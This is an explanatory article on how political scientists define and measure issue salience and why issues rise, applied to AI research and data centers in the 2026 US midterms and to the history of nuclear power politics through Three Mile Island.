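# When AI research and hardware become issues in national politics

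## What political salience means and how it is measured

Political scientists call the attention and weight that people give an issue its *salience*. Engineers, company managers and a few regulators settle most questions about a new technology, and few voters notice. Occasionally a technology becomes more salient: parties take positions on it, legislators write bills, and voters come across it in campaign advertisements or on the ballot. Nuclear power became a political issue in this way in the 1970s, as did genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s. In the United States, artificial intelligence (AI) had become one by the midterm elections of November 2026.

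The politics of AI concerns research, which builds more capable models, and hardware acquisition, which equips that research. Developers buy specialized chips, often tens of thousands at a time, build data centers (buildings full of computers) to house them, and secure electricity from the power grid. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, so the local utility may have to add lines or power plants, and other customers may pay part of the cost through their bills. Different government bodies have authority over different steps. In the United States, the federal government controls chip exports, cities and counties grant building permits, and state commissions regulate most electricity rates.

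### Salience, opinion, knowledge and politicization

At its core, political salience is how much attention and weight people give an issue, as distinct from which side they take on it. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, recounts that voting researchers first used the term for the importance an individual voter attaches to an issue when judging candidates, and later applied it to whole publics. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, finds the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Salience is also relative, because people have limited time and mental bandwidth. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), point out that an economic crisis can therefore push immigration out of voters' minds even though nothing about immigration has changed.

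The salience of an issue is separate from people's opinion on it. Large majorities of voters in the 2026 midterms opposed building data centers in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That alone doesn't show whether data centers affected anyone's vote, because people will give pollsters opinions on many things they otherwise never think about.

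Evidence is mixed on whether people know more about the issues that are salient to them. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion*, an analysis of a 1988 telephone survey of 746 Indiana residents, found that people to whom the federal budget deficit was more salient knew more about its possible causes and solutions, and were more likely to sign petitions, attend meetings and vote. But Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found that many respondents who named the prominent issues of the 2005 British campaign as most important were not particularly knowledgeable. Some of them may have been reporting what the campaign was about rather than what they themselves cared about.

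For an issue to be politicized, it must be highly salient, people must take opposed positions on it, and the circle of people taking part in the dispute must grow, all at the same time. This scheme owes much to the political scientist Pieter de Wilde, who developed it for disputes over the European Union. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applies a variant to AI, with polarization, intensity of media coverage, and resonance with the public as the conditions. That version splits salience into media coverage and public resonance, and covers less about who takes part. Growing participation is worth keeping as a separate condition because the change in question is the spread of the issue from specialists to voters.

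An issue can meet some of these conditions and miss others. In *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Desjardins and Anderson described opposition to AI data centers as uniting voters at a time of division. Salience was high and new people were getting involved, but the sharp disagreement was between residents and developers rather than between the parties' voters.

### Electoral and legislative salience

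Electoral salience is how much an issue affects the way people vote and what candidates campaign on. Legislative salience is how much the issue features in a legislature's bills, hearings, speeches and votes. An issue can have either kind without the other.

Legislators often work hard on issues that don't decide elections. In 1977 members of Congress introduced many bills on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, but hardly any voters chose a candidate because of it. Organized minorities help explain this. Kustov and Dennison describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one subject, write to their representatives and give money to candidates. These groups can keep an issue before a legislature, or block a bill that most people support, even when the average voter pays little attention to it.

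An issue can be prominent in a campaign while the legislature isn't debating it, just because of the calendar. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in 2026 had built hard-line stances against data centers into their platforms. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so none was under way to debate the subject during the Texas campaign.

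### Asking voters

The oldest survey measure is the most-important-problem question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the open form, respondents name one problem in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. In the closed form, they choose one from a list.

Wlezien's criticism of the "most important problem" question, published in final form in 2005, is that it confuses how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. He starts from a standard model of voting in which a voter *i* gives each issue *j* a weight *b*, and the weights add up to 1. The voter wants policy at position *S*, and actual policy is at *Q*. The weight is the issue's importance, and the distance |*S* − *Q*| is how much of a problem it is. An "important problem" is the product *b* × |*S* − *Q*|,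 and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

Suppose a voter gives health care a weight of 0.3 and energy a weight of 0.1. Health care policy is 2 points away from what she wants, and energy policy is 8 points away. Multiplying weight by distance gives health care a score of 0.6 and energy 0.8, so she names energy as the top problem, although health care matters three times as much to her. The share of people who name an issue can therefore rise for three reasons: they may have come to care more about it, conditions in that area may have worsened, or conditions in another area may have improved enough that the other issue no longer ranks first.

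Wlezien tested how much this matters using Gallup data for 1973–2000 and two rough measures of how bad things were: an index of leading economic indicators, and Americans' net dislike of Russia as a stand-in for threats from abroad. The two measures accounted for about 73 percent of the variance in mentions of the economy, just under 60 percent for foreign affairs and about 68 percent for everything else. The remaining variance is the most that changes in importance could explain, and it includes survey error. Changing the question's wording does not fix this. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers about the most important "issue" with answers about the most important "problem" and found them strikingly similar.

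The standard wording also limits answers to one country and the present, which suits AI poorly because its critics worry mainly about the future. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of the question. When asked about the country's most important problem today, 1 percent named global warming or the environment. When asked what would be the most serious future threat to the world if nobody acted to stop it, 25 percent did, making it the most common answer. Each group had only slightly more than 200 people, but a telephone survey produced similar results, 2 percent and 21 percent.

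Offering a list of answers also changes what people say. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 presidential election, 58 percent of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when interviewers read out five options, but only 35 percent named it when asked without a list. In the open version, 43 percent gave an answer that was not among the five options. A closed question therefore misses a new issue until a pollster adds it, and then probably overstates its importance. Open questions can also miss an issue when pollsters sort the answers into categories. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that many people blame data centers for higher electricity bills. A respondent with that complaint may well say "the cost of living", and the pollster will record the answer under that category.

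With the factor question, pollsters ask how much a given issue mattered to a person's vote, so many issues can score high at once. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012) compared this kind of rating with an open question in a single poll. When asked the open question, 8 percent of likely voters named the federal deficit as most important to their vote, while 38 percent of those who rated it from a list called it extremely important. The gap has been even wider for AI. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3 percent of respondents in an October 2026 poll named data centers as the top issue, while a majority in exit polls called them crucial or a major factor.

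Survey respondents give up nothing by rating an issue important, and the evidence that these ratings predict votes is weak. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, examined 48 measures of issue importance from US election surveys between 1980 and 2008. For each measure, they tested whether a voter's closeness to a candidate on the issue predicted the vote more strongly among people who rated the issue important. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 8 cases, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and negative in 12.

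A national sample then chose between invented candidates with randomly assigned positions, so voters could not simply have copied their views from a favored politician. Stated importance again made little consistent difference. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) had reported a similar result decades earlier, though some other studies did find an effect. Issues may still affect votes, but these findings mean that people are poor judges of which issues affect theirs.

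### Counting what politicians, journalists and councils do

Surveys rarely reach the people who run institutions. Epstein and Segal (2000) note in *Measuring Issue Salience* that scholars cannot poll US Supreme Court justices on which cases matter to them, so they use surrogate measures, which have their own problems. For past technologies, surrogate measures are often the only evidence of salience that survives.

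Media counts track how many articles mention a subject. They depend heavily on the search terms and on which articles a researcher can obtain. Allaham and colleagues assembled 40 keywords for AI and found 921,057 links to articles from outlets in six countries. Restricting these to a standard list of news outlets left 178,172. They could download only 31,252 of those, or 17.5 percent, because the rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Such a count can still show a trend if the procedure stays the same from year to year. But many articles about AI concern products or share prices rather than politics. Journalists also follow their audience's interests as well as shaping them, so a rise in coverage may be a result of salience rather than its cause.

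Bills and hearings leave dated public records, so they are convenient for comparing decades. But they can happen with little political support. One member of Congress can introduce a bill with no prospect of passing it, several members can introduce nearly the same bill, and a single committee chair can schedule a string of hearings. A bill that clears a committee is therefore better evidence of salience than ten that never get a hearing.

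Floor time is scarcer, so the share of parliamentary speech about an issue is harder to inflate. Researchers search transcripts for a list of terms and then remove irrelevant matches. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026) found that its AI search terms matched 1.06 percent of speeches across 33 parliaments in 2023 and 1.70 percent in early 2026, before any irrelevant matches were removed. Counts of floor debate leave out committees, where legislators do much of the detailed work on technical subjects.

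Campaign advertising is expensive, so it is good evidence of what professionals think will win votes. It becomes hard to interpret when candidates agree on an issue. Reason argues that this happened in 2026, when candidates from both parties turned against data centers and Democrats struggled to set themselves apart by attacking them. The subject of an advertisement can also differ from its funder's motive. A super PAC (a US campaign group that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate) can exist to influence AI policy but fill its advertisements with immigration or taxes, so researchers need to count subject and motive separately.

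Everyone who turns out can vote on a ballot measure, including people who had never thought about the question, so the result measures opinion. In many cases it also has legal force. The evidence of salience is that someone made the effort to put the question on the ballot. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local contests in November 2026. Those places are not a random sample of the country, because contests tend to arise where a developer has plans or opponents have organized. The same limitation applies to restrictions that local councils adopt themselves, such as moratoriums (temporary legal halts on new permits). These can be early signs of a national issue or signs of one unpopular project.

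### An invented electorate

In a hypothetical election with 1,000 voters and two candidates, one issue is the top concern of 5 voters and a major factor for 550. It is decisive for 20, meaning they would otherwise have voted for the other candidate. The 5 need not be among the 20, since they may be loyal partisans whose votes were never in doubt.

| Indicator | Reading | Bearing on who wins |
|---|---|---|
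| Most-important-problem question | 0.5 percent | Slight |
| Factor question | 55 percent | Slight, since most of the 550 would have voted the same way anyway |
| Decisive voters (no standard poll counts them reliably) | 2 percent | Direct, depending on how they split and how close the race is |
| Media counts, bills, hearings, speeches | No fixed value; journalists and legislators may react to the 550 or ignore them | Indirect |
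| Campaign advertising | Perhaps heavy, if both campaigns want to please the 550 | Indirect; it may change who the 20 are |
| Ballot measure | Depends on opinion; if 700 favor a ban, it passes 700 to 300 | None directly, though it settles the policy |

The first figure is small and sensitive to chance. A poll of 500 people from a much larger electorate with the same proportions would find two or three mentions on average, and about one such poll in twelve would find none.

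Suppose that without the issue Adams would have won by 510 votes to 490. Every voter who switches moves the margin by two. If all 20 switch to Baker, she wins 510 to 490. If 10 switch each way, the result stays the same. She needs at least 16 to switch to her, which gives her a win of 502 to 498 if the other 4 switch to Adams. If Adams had led by more than 40 votes without the issue, no split of the 20 could have beaten him.

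The 550 have a different kind of influence, because they can affect what the candidates promise. If both candidates adopt the position that most of the 550 hold, the issue no longer separates the candidates and may stop deciding anyone's vote. Its measured effect on the result would then be zero, even though the next officeholder, whoever wins, has promised to act on it.

### Thresholds

Percentages are hard to compare across decades and countries because pollsters word questions differently and the press has changed. The date something first happened is easier to establish. The events below mark stages in an issue's rise, but their order can vary, and a technology may get a national law without ever featuring in a campaign.

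- **First local restriction:** a council or county limits or halts the activity.
- **First national bill:** a member of the national legislature introduces a measure aimed at the technology. A first committee hearing deserves its own date.
- **First party platform:** a party with seats in the legislature commits itself to a position.
- **First two-sided contest:** both sides in a race for office advertise on the issue.
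- **First public vote:** citizens decide a question about the technology in a referendum or ballot measure.
- **First national law:** a binding statute takes effect, as distinct from guidelines or an executive order.

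## Explanations of why an issue rises when it does

Public attention to an issue often changes much faster than the underlying conditions. Political scientists have several explanations for this, which differ on who acts first and therefore on the order in which to expect local restrictions, bills and party platforms.

### Downs: the attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that American attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages. First, some experts are alarmed by a harmful condition that most people ignore. Then, often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed and confident that government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that the problem comes partly from things they benefit from, as smog comes largely from cars that millions of people want to drive. Interest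 then declines as people get discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though more on average than before the cycle began, and agencies created at the peak usually survive.

Downs thought conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards. Attention should therefore follow dramatic events rather than peaks in harm, and it should fall once people see the costs of solving the problem. He limited the claim to problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population. The problems must also stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and must not be exciting in themselves. Economic problems hurt too many people to qualify. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, notes that economic conditions are a perennial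 concern in Gallup's surveys, while most other issues come and go.

The environment, Downs's own example, fits his cycle fairly well. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review in Resources of a decade of polling, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. The environmental writer Donella Meadows wrote in a 1995 column that she had watched the media go through the cycle twice with the environment. The first wave of excitement lasted almost a decade after Earth Day in 1970, although Downs expected such excitement to be brief.

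An issue that stayed prominent for decades after its costs became clear would count against Downs, as would one whose prominence rose and fell closely with the measured harm. But he let the stages vary in length, so a defender can always reply that the decline hasn't started. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, gives firmer evidence about one part of the sequence. Organizational activity in government peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern, so a new agency is a poor sign that an issue is about to rise.

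### Kingdon: problems, policies and politics

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about governments rather than the public. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as an explanation of policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon separated three streams of activity:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should act on, perhaps because a statistic worsens or because of a focusing event (a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws attention to a problem).
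- In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood.

A major change becomes possible when the streams meet in a short "policy window", though most windows close without one. The streams usually meet because a persistent advocate ties a ready proposal to the problem of the day. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the three streams can occur in any order. Solutions may have to exist in advance, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out new options.

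In Downs's account, the public becomes alarmed and government then looks for an answer, so proposals should date from after the alarm. If Kingdon is right, a law that passes soon after an accident should have older drafts, possibly written to solve some other problem. His theory would be weakened if legislators regularly wrote major laws from scratch within weeks of an accident. His claim about windows is harder to test because researchers tend to identify a window by the law that resulted from it.

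In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Anton Leicht (2026) expected little federal AI legislation before the midterm elections, since Democrats could campaign on the issue and probably get better terms later. He forecast an opportunity to legislate shortly after the new Congress took office, when few lawmakers would be content to do nothing. He thought this opportunity would end around late 2027, once presidential candidates started building their profiles, because politicians who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it.

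### Baumgartner and Jones: monopolies, images and venues

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in a 1991 article and the book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why specialists can run a policy undisturbed for decades and then lose control of it within a few years. In their account, Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave thousands of others to small communities of officials, legislators and interested companies. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call such a community a *policy monopoly* when a single interest dominates it. A monopoly needs an institution responsible for the policy and a favorable *policy image*, a mixture of facts and emotional appeals that people outside the community accept.

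*The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 book proposal, begins its account of pesticides in 1957, when Agriculture Department officials convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly the whole South from the air. Two decades later, the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. Nuclear power went through a similar reversal.

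A policy monopoly breaks up in steps. Critics promote a different image of the policy, for example danger in place of progress. People who used to leave the subject to experts now feel qualified to take part. Critics who lose in one *venue* (a body that decides the issue) try another, such as a court, a state legislature or a different committee of Congress. Newcomers usually want change, and the attention they attract brings in more newcomers. Baumgartner and Jones call the result "subsystem collapse", which happens when interests that do not generally support the industry gain a critical part in policy (1991 article, passage reproduced in Hudson, *Subsystem collapse*). Any new rules and agencies can outlast the public's interest in the issue.

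On this account, an issue should stay quiet for a long time and then rise suddenly, and a small trigger can be enough. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping sand slowly on a pile, which produces many small landslides and a few huge ones. They tested the general pattern on annual changes in 60 categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2003. They found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and more extreme ones than in a bell curve, which is roughly what the changes should form if government adjusted smoothly to circumstances. This is good evidence that policy changes in bursts, but it does not show that new images or venues cause the bursts.

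Baumgartner and colleagues' account of crime policy in the 1960s addresses timing more directly. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot identify press coverage, public concern or hearings as the primary cause, because each reinforced the others. The theory thus predicts that these indicators will rise together, but not which will rise first or in what year.

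If the same specialists sharply reversed a policy without a change in venue or in the policy's image, that would be a serious problem for the theory. Conflict among specialists doesn't always spread. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study of federal land management in which communities with open disputes avoided disruption by managing the conflict.

### Wilson and Culpepper: who pays and who notices

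James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a proposal depend on who would bear its costs and who would get its benefits.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for it | Expected politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group | A small group | Interest-group politics | Organized sides fight or bargain, and most of the public stays out |
| A small group | Nearly everyone | Entrepreneurial politics | Little happens until an advocate, scandal or crisis mobilizes the public |
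| Nearly everyone | A small group | Client politics | Quiet arrangements favor the small group |
| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian politics | The outcome depends on broad opinion and on the parties |

A safety rule for a new technology usually burdens a few companies and offers each member of the public a small or uncertain benefit. The companies have a strong reason to oppose the rule, and few other people have much reason to defend it, so it may have to wait for someone like Ralph Nader, whose campaign helped bring about American car safety law in 1966. The neighbors of a building site, by contrast, expect noise or lower property values, and they can easily object to the local council. Wilson's scheme therefore predicts that local disputes over sites will come before national disputes over the technology, even if the national stakes are greater.

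A lasting mass movement would count against Wilson's explanation if its members had little to gain or lose and it formed before the people directly affected had organized. Wilson meant costs and benefits as people perceive them. That is realistic, but researchers may be tempted to infer the perceived cost from the protest they are trying to explain.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to see what companies gain when the public isn't paying attention. Voters rarely follow takeover rules, so parties and legislatures largely left them to organized managers, whose expertise and lobbying capacity legislators deferred to. Those advantages shrink when the public cares about an issue, as it does about executive pay. If Culpepper is right, companies will try to keep disputes technical,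 and they will start losing only after public attention rises. An industry that got its way as easily in a widely followed dispute as in an obscure one would be evidence against him.

Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests that high attention hurts an industry mainly when its image is bad. They describe waves of enthusiasm as well as waves of criticism, and during waves of enthusiasm, industries build the institutions that later protect them.

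### Voters first or politicians first

In Downs's account, the public becomes alarmed first and politicians then respond. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) supports the opposite order, at least for opinions. Zaller argued that people form opinions from the messages that reach them and tend to reject those that conflict with their loyalties, if they know enough to notice the conflict. The most attentive citizens are the most likely to adopt a view that leaders share, but they move apart by party when leaders split along party lines. Division among voters should therefore come after division among politicians and appear first among people who follow politics closely.

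Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, to test whether voters choose a party for its position on an issue or adopt the position of the party they already support. In a hypothetical example, parties A and B have 100 voters each, and half of each group favors restricting a technology. Party A then comes out for restriction and party B against it. If people vote on the issue, the 50 B voters who favor restriction move to A, and the 50 A voters who oppose it move to B. If they follow their party instead, nobody switches, but the 50 opponents in A come to favor restriction and the 50 B voters who favored it come to oppose it. In both cases, A ends up with 100 voters who favor restriction and B with 100 who oppose it, so researchers need interviews from before the change to tell which happened.

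In a 2009 article, Lenz reanalyzed four cases, including the debate over Social Security in the 2000 US presidential election, and found little evidence that attention to an issue had made people vote on it. Many had learned where their preferred candidate or party stood and then adopted that position. He extended the argument in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Panel surveys in which many voters kept their opinions and changed parties would be evidence against it.

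These findings are about which side people take, so they don't fully contradict Downs. Residents could notice a technology because of a construction site and only later learn from their party what to think about national rules for it. If so, concern should rise before the parties take positions, and Republican and Democratic voters should diverge only afterwards. If politicians also create the attention, concern should stay flat until they start talking about the technology. Leicht thinks politicians often lead, and that the belief that AI will be a big political issue can make it one.

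According to the theory of *issue ownership*, best known from John Petrocik's 1996 account, voters trust particular parties on particular subjects, and each party gains by campaigning on its own. A new technology has no obvious owner. Chueri and Törnberg, summarizing research on digitalization that includes König and Wenzelburger (2019), report that parties often avoid technological issues when ownership is unclear. When parties do engage, they interpret the issue through their ideology and their reputation for competence. One would therefore expect parties to ignore a new technology until one of them can connect it to a subject it already owns. If parties competed heavily over a technology before any of them had made such a connection, issue ownership would explain little.

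Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliamentary speeches about AI and work gives this mixed support. The radical left called most clearly for restriction, which matches its reputation for defending insecure workers. But the radical right mostly promoted AI, even though earlier research links exposure to automation with votes for such parties, so it passed up voters it might have mobilized. Even after allowing for ideology, governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and opposition parties as a threat. Parliaments were also debating AI's effects on jobs before those effects were settled, whereas in Downs's sequence the harm is usually at its worst before the public notices.

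### New issues that attach to old ones

All of these explanations treat the new technology as an issue in its own right, but Leicht's *Seductive Salience* argues that AI mostly isn't one. AI's economic benefits are spread thinly and hard to trace, while the losses are local and easy to see. Voters will notice that AI is important without knowing exactly what it is doing, so they can blame it for unemployment or cultural change whatever the real cause. Politicians then fit AI into what they were already saying. On Leicht's reading, this is how Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations, came to advocate a pause, and how Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, became a critic of AI labs.

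If Leicht is right, the salience of AI depends on how well a story connects it to an existing grievance and how angry people are about that grievance. It should rise and fall more with prices and job prospects than with the abilities of AI systems. Surveys would also understate it, because concern about AI would show up as worry about jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies. As Leicht wrote in his earlier essay, "once it's salient, we don't call it AI anymore". Chueri and Törnberg similarly argue that new technologies enter party competition through existing political vocabularies.

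The best reply to Leicht's view is that attachment to older concerns explains the form a dispute takes better than it explains when the dispute starts. People complained about prices and corporate power long before they complained about AI, so a constant grievance cannot account for a sudden rise. Something has to make the connection to AI believable, such as a building site or a higher electricity bill, and the technology is then part of the cause. In some cases the connection is correct, because if a data center does raise local bills, a complaint about bills is a complaint about the data center. The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute, since almost any concern can be redescribed as an older one. A fair test would compare places with similar price increases, some with data centers and some without. Opposition in both would support Leicht's view, while opposition mainly near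 the sites would indicate that the technology matters independently.

Leicht concludes that companies and advocates of regulation should settle the questions that need precision, such as safety rules for the most capable AI models, before the public is paying attention. Culpepper's findings suggest that such quiet bargaining favors business, but Leicht argues that supporters of AI regulation now have money, policy ideas and access in Washington, unlike the small groups that fought the tobacco industry. He concedes that his plan delays the public's say, and says this concern keeps him up at night.

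### Questions for each case

The evidence for older technologies is rarely good enough to test every theory, but five questions can separate many of them:

1. Who bore a visible cost, and were they the first to organize? If the first opponents had little at stake, Wilson's scheme is in trouble.
2. Was there a focusing event, and had attention already started to rise before it? An accident late in the rise may have sped it up, but it can't have started it.
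3. Which venue opened to the critics, and did they get in before or after the public image of the technology changed?
4. Did a party gain by taking up the issue, and did it move before its voters did? Where panel surveys are missing, the dates of platforms and polls are the next best evidence.
5. Did the attention last? If it faded, the laws and agencies left behind may still matter more than the polls from the peak.

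## Nuclear power in the United States, Sweden and Austria

In the United States, nearly two decades passed between the first nuclear power plant and the first statewide vote on nuclear power. In Sweden, less than five years passed between the first large reactor and an election in which reactors were a main issue. Austrians voted on their first large reactor before it had produced any electricity. All of these votes took place before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which people often blame for the industry's political decline.

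### Promotion by a closed circle

In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had sole jurisdiction over nuclear research and development, and armed police guarded its offices in the Capitol, as Lanouette recounts in *Nuclear Power in America* (1985). A 1954 law then opened the technology to private companies and made the Commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* later described a "self-serving network of cooperation" among the Commission, the Joint Committee, manufacturers, fuel suppliers, utilities and large financial institutions.

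Most Americans accepted nuclear power at first. In a February 1956 poll, 69 percent of respondents said they would have "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. In a 1960 national survey, 64 percent favored using atomic power to produce electricity, and only 6 percent opposed it. J. Samuel Walker, who reports these polls in his history *Three Mile Island*, finds that utilities were less eager, because coal and oil were cheap and reactors were not yet commercially proven. By 1962, only six fairly small, privately owned plants were supplying the grid.

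Manufacturers overcame this reluctance by selling at a loss. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, and Westinghouse followed with similar contracts. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but utilities, which had ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, ordered 68 in the next three years. Designs grew to as much as 1,100 megawatts, although operators had experience only with units of 200 megawatts or less. The boom brought reactors close to many more people, and the larger designs raised new questions about safety.

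### Neighbors, courts and regulators

In the early 1960s, residents fought proposed nuclear plants at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California, and helped to stop all three. Some of their objections were local, such as the risk of earthquakes or the dense population nearby. They also feared radiation, and Walker traces that fear to a scientific debate over fallout from nuclear bomb tests, which had reached newspapers and political campaigns in the late 1950s. Wilson's scheme, in which people near a site organize first, explains who opposed these plants but not why they feared radiation.

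Opposition spread as utilities ordered more plants. Critics attacked the hot water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers, then the small amounts of radiation that escaped in normal operation, then the risk of a meltdown. Several national figures in the opposition began by fighting a single plant. David Comey, who taught Soviet studies at Cornell University, organized a successful campaign in 1968 against a plant on nearby Cayuga Lake, and a Chicago group then hired him to oppose nuclear power more widely. Myron Cherry, a Chicago lawyer, was assigned in 1969 to give the builder of a Michigan plant a "hard time", and went on to fight many other plants.

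Federal licensing helped opponents of nuclear power because outsiders could take part in the hearings on each plant and question the builder's experts. The courts then let them raise more issues. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh all environmental damage, including damage unrelated to radiation, and in July 1971 a federal court agreed. The ruling covered every plant under construction or licensing review. The Commission did not appeal and rewrote its procedures, which added to a growing backlog of applications.

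The Commission also lost authority in a dispute over emergency cooling. It learned in 1971 that the systems meant to flood an overheating reactor core might not work as designed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only two or three hundred members, challenged the Commission's new standards, and the hearings lasted a year and a half. The group's leaders thought the press was paying too little attention, so in November 1972 they recruited Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner. Nader soon told about 3 million viewers of a television talk show that the risks outweighed the benefits. The scientists were not defending their own neighborhoods, so they fit Wilson's other route into politics, in which an advocate mobilizes a public whose members each have only a small stake.

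Congress then dismantled the arrangement it had made in 1946. A law of October 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 Congress also abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among other committees. The industry had therefore lost both of the government bodies that favored it two years before the Three Mile Island accident.

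### The California ballot measure

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15. It would have restricted nuclear plants unless the industry accepted full liability for accidents and the state legislature confirmed that the safety systems worked and the waste could be stored safely. About two-thirds voted no. That November, voters in six other states rejected similar measures.

Shortly before the California vote, the legislature had passed milder laws, partly to head off the proposition. One barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. No utility has started building a new nuclear plant in California since. Opponents of nuclear power lost the vote by two to one but still got much of what they wanted, so the election returns alone understate the issue's importance.

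### What changed before the accident

Baumgartner and Jones measured the nuclear industry's decline from public records. They coded articles in the Readers' Guide, an index of American magazines, as favorable or critical based on their titles, and coded congressional hearings similarly. They compared the results with regulatory data and stock indices. This work led to the Policy Agendas Project, whose datasets Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe in *Studying Policy Dynamics*.

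Magazine titles about nuclear power went from mostly favorable to mostly critical around 1970, before much of the growth in coverage and hearings. Titles are a crude guide to the content of articles, but they are good enough to show a change in tone. As the number of hearings grew, they became more critical and more committees held them. Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, made the same observation about hearings in the early 1980s, though he warned against concluding that officials had become as wary of reactors as the public.

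In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) measured the regulatory burden on the industry and found a turning point at about the same date, around 1970, when new requirements multiplied and licensing times began to lengthen. He also found that, starting in the 1970s, liberal states were more likely than others to intervene in federal licensing cases. The states were thus divided over reactors along ideological lines before the national parties took opposite sides.

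| Date | Change in the United States | Time before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1970 | Magazine titles turn critical; safety rules multiply and licensing slows | 9 years |
| July 1971 | Court widens environmental review in the Calvert Cliffs case | Almost 8 years |
| 1972–1976 | Print coverage of nuclear issues grows fivefold | 3 to 7 years |
| 1973 | Reactor orders peak at 44 | More than 5 years |
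| October 1974 | Congress votes to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission | 4½ years |
| June 1976 | Californians vote on Proposition 15 | Almost 3 years |
| October 1978 | Harris poll first finds strong majority opposition to a local plant | 5 months |

Utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 from 1975 through 1978. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of the 191 projects planned or under way and canceled 9. Lanouette counts 40 canceled orders in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident and another 61 between the accident and 1985.

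The slump in reactor orders had economic as well as political causes. Walker names the energy crisis of 1973 as the immediate cause. It raised utilities' fuel bills and worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive, and the accompanying recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Reactors suffered more than coal plants because they cost more to build. Orders had also slumped once before, when nuclear power was much less controversial. According to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, the nuclear share of new generating commitments fell from over 50 percent in 1967 to around 15 percent in the first nine months of 1969, as costs rose and schedules slipped. The share then recovered. Politics did make plants slower and more expensive to license, but order figures alone don't show how many orders this prevented.

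### What the accident changed

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island caused part of a reactor core to melt. Little radiation escaped, but officials gave conflicting information for days, and the governor urged pregnant women and young children to leave the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 theaters twelve days before the accident.

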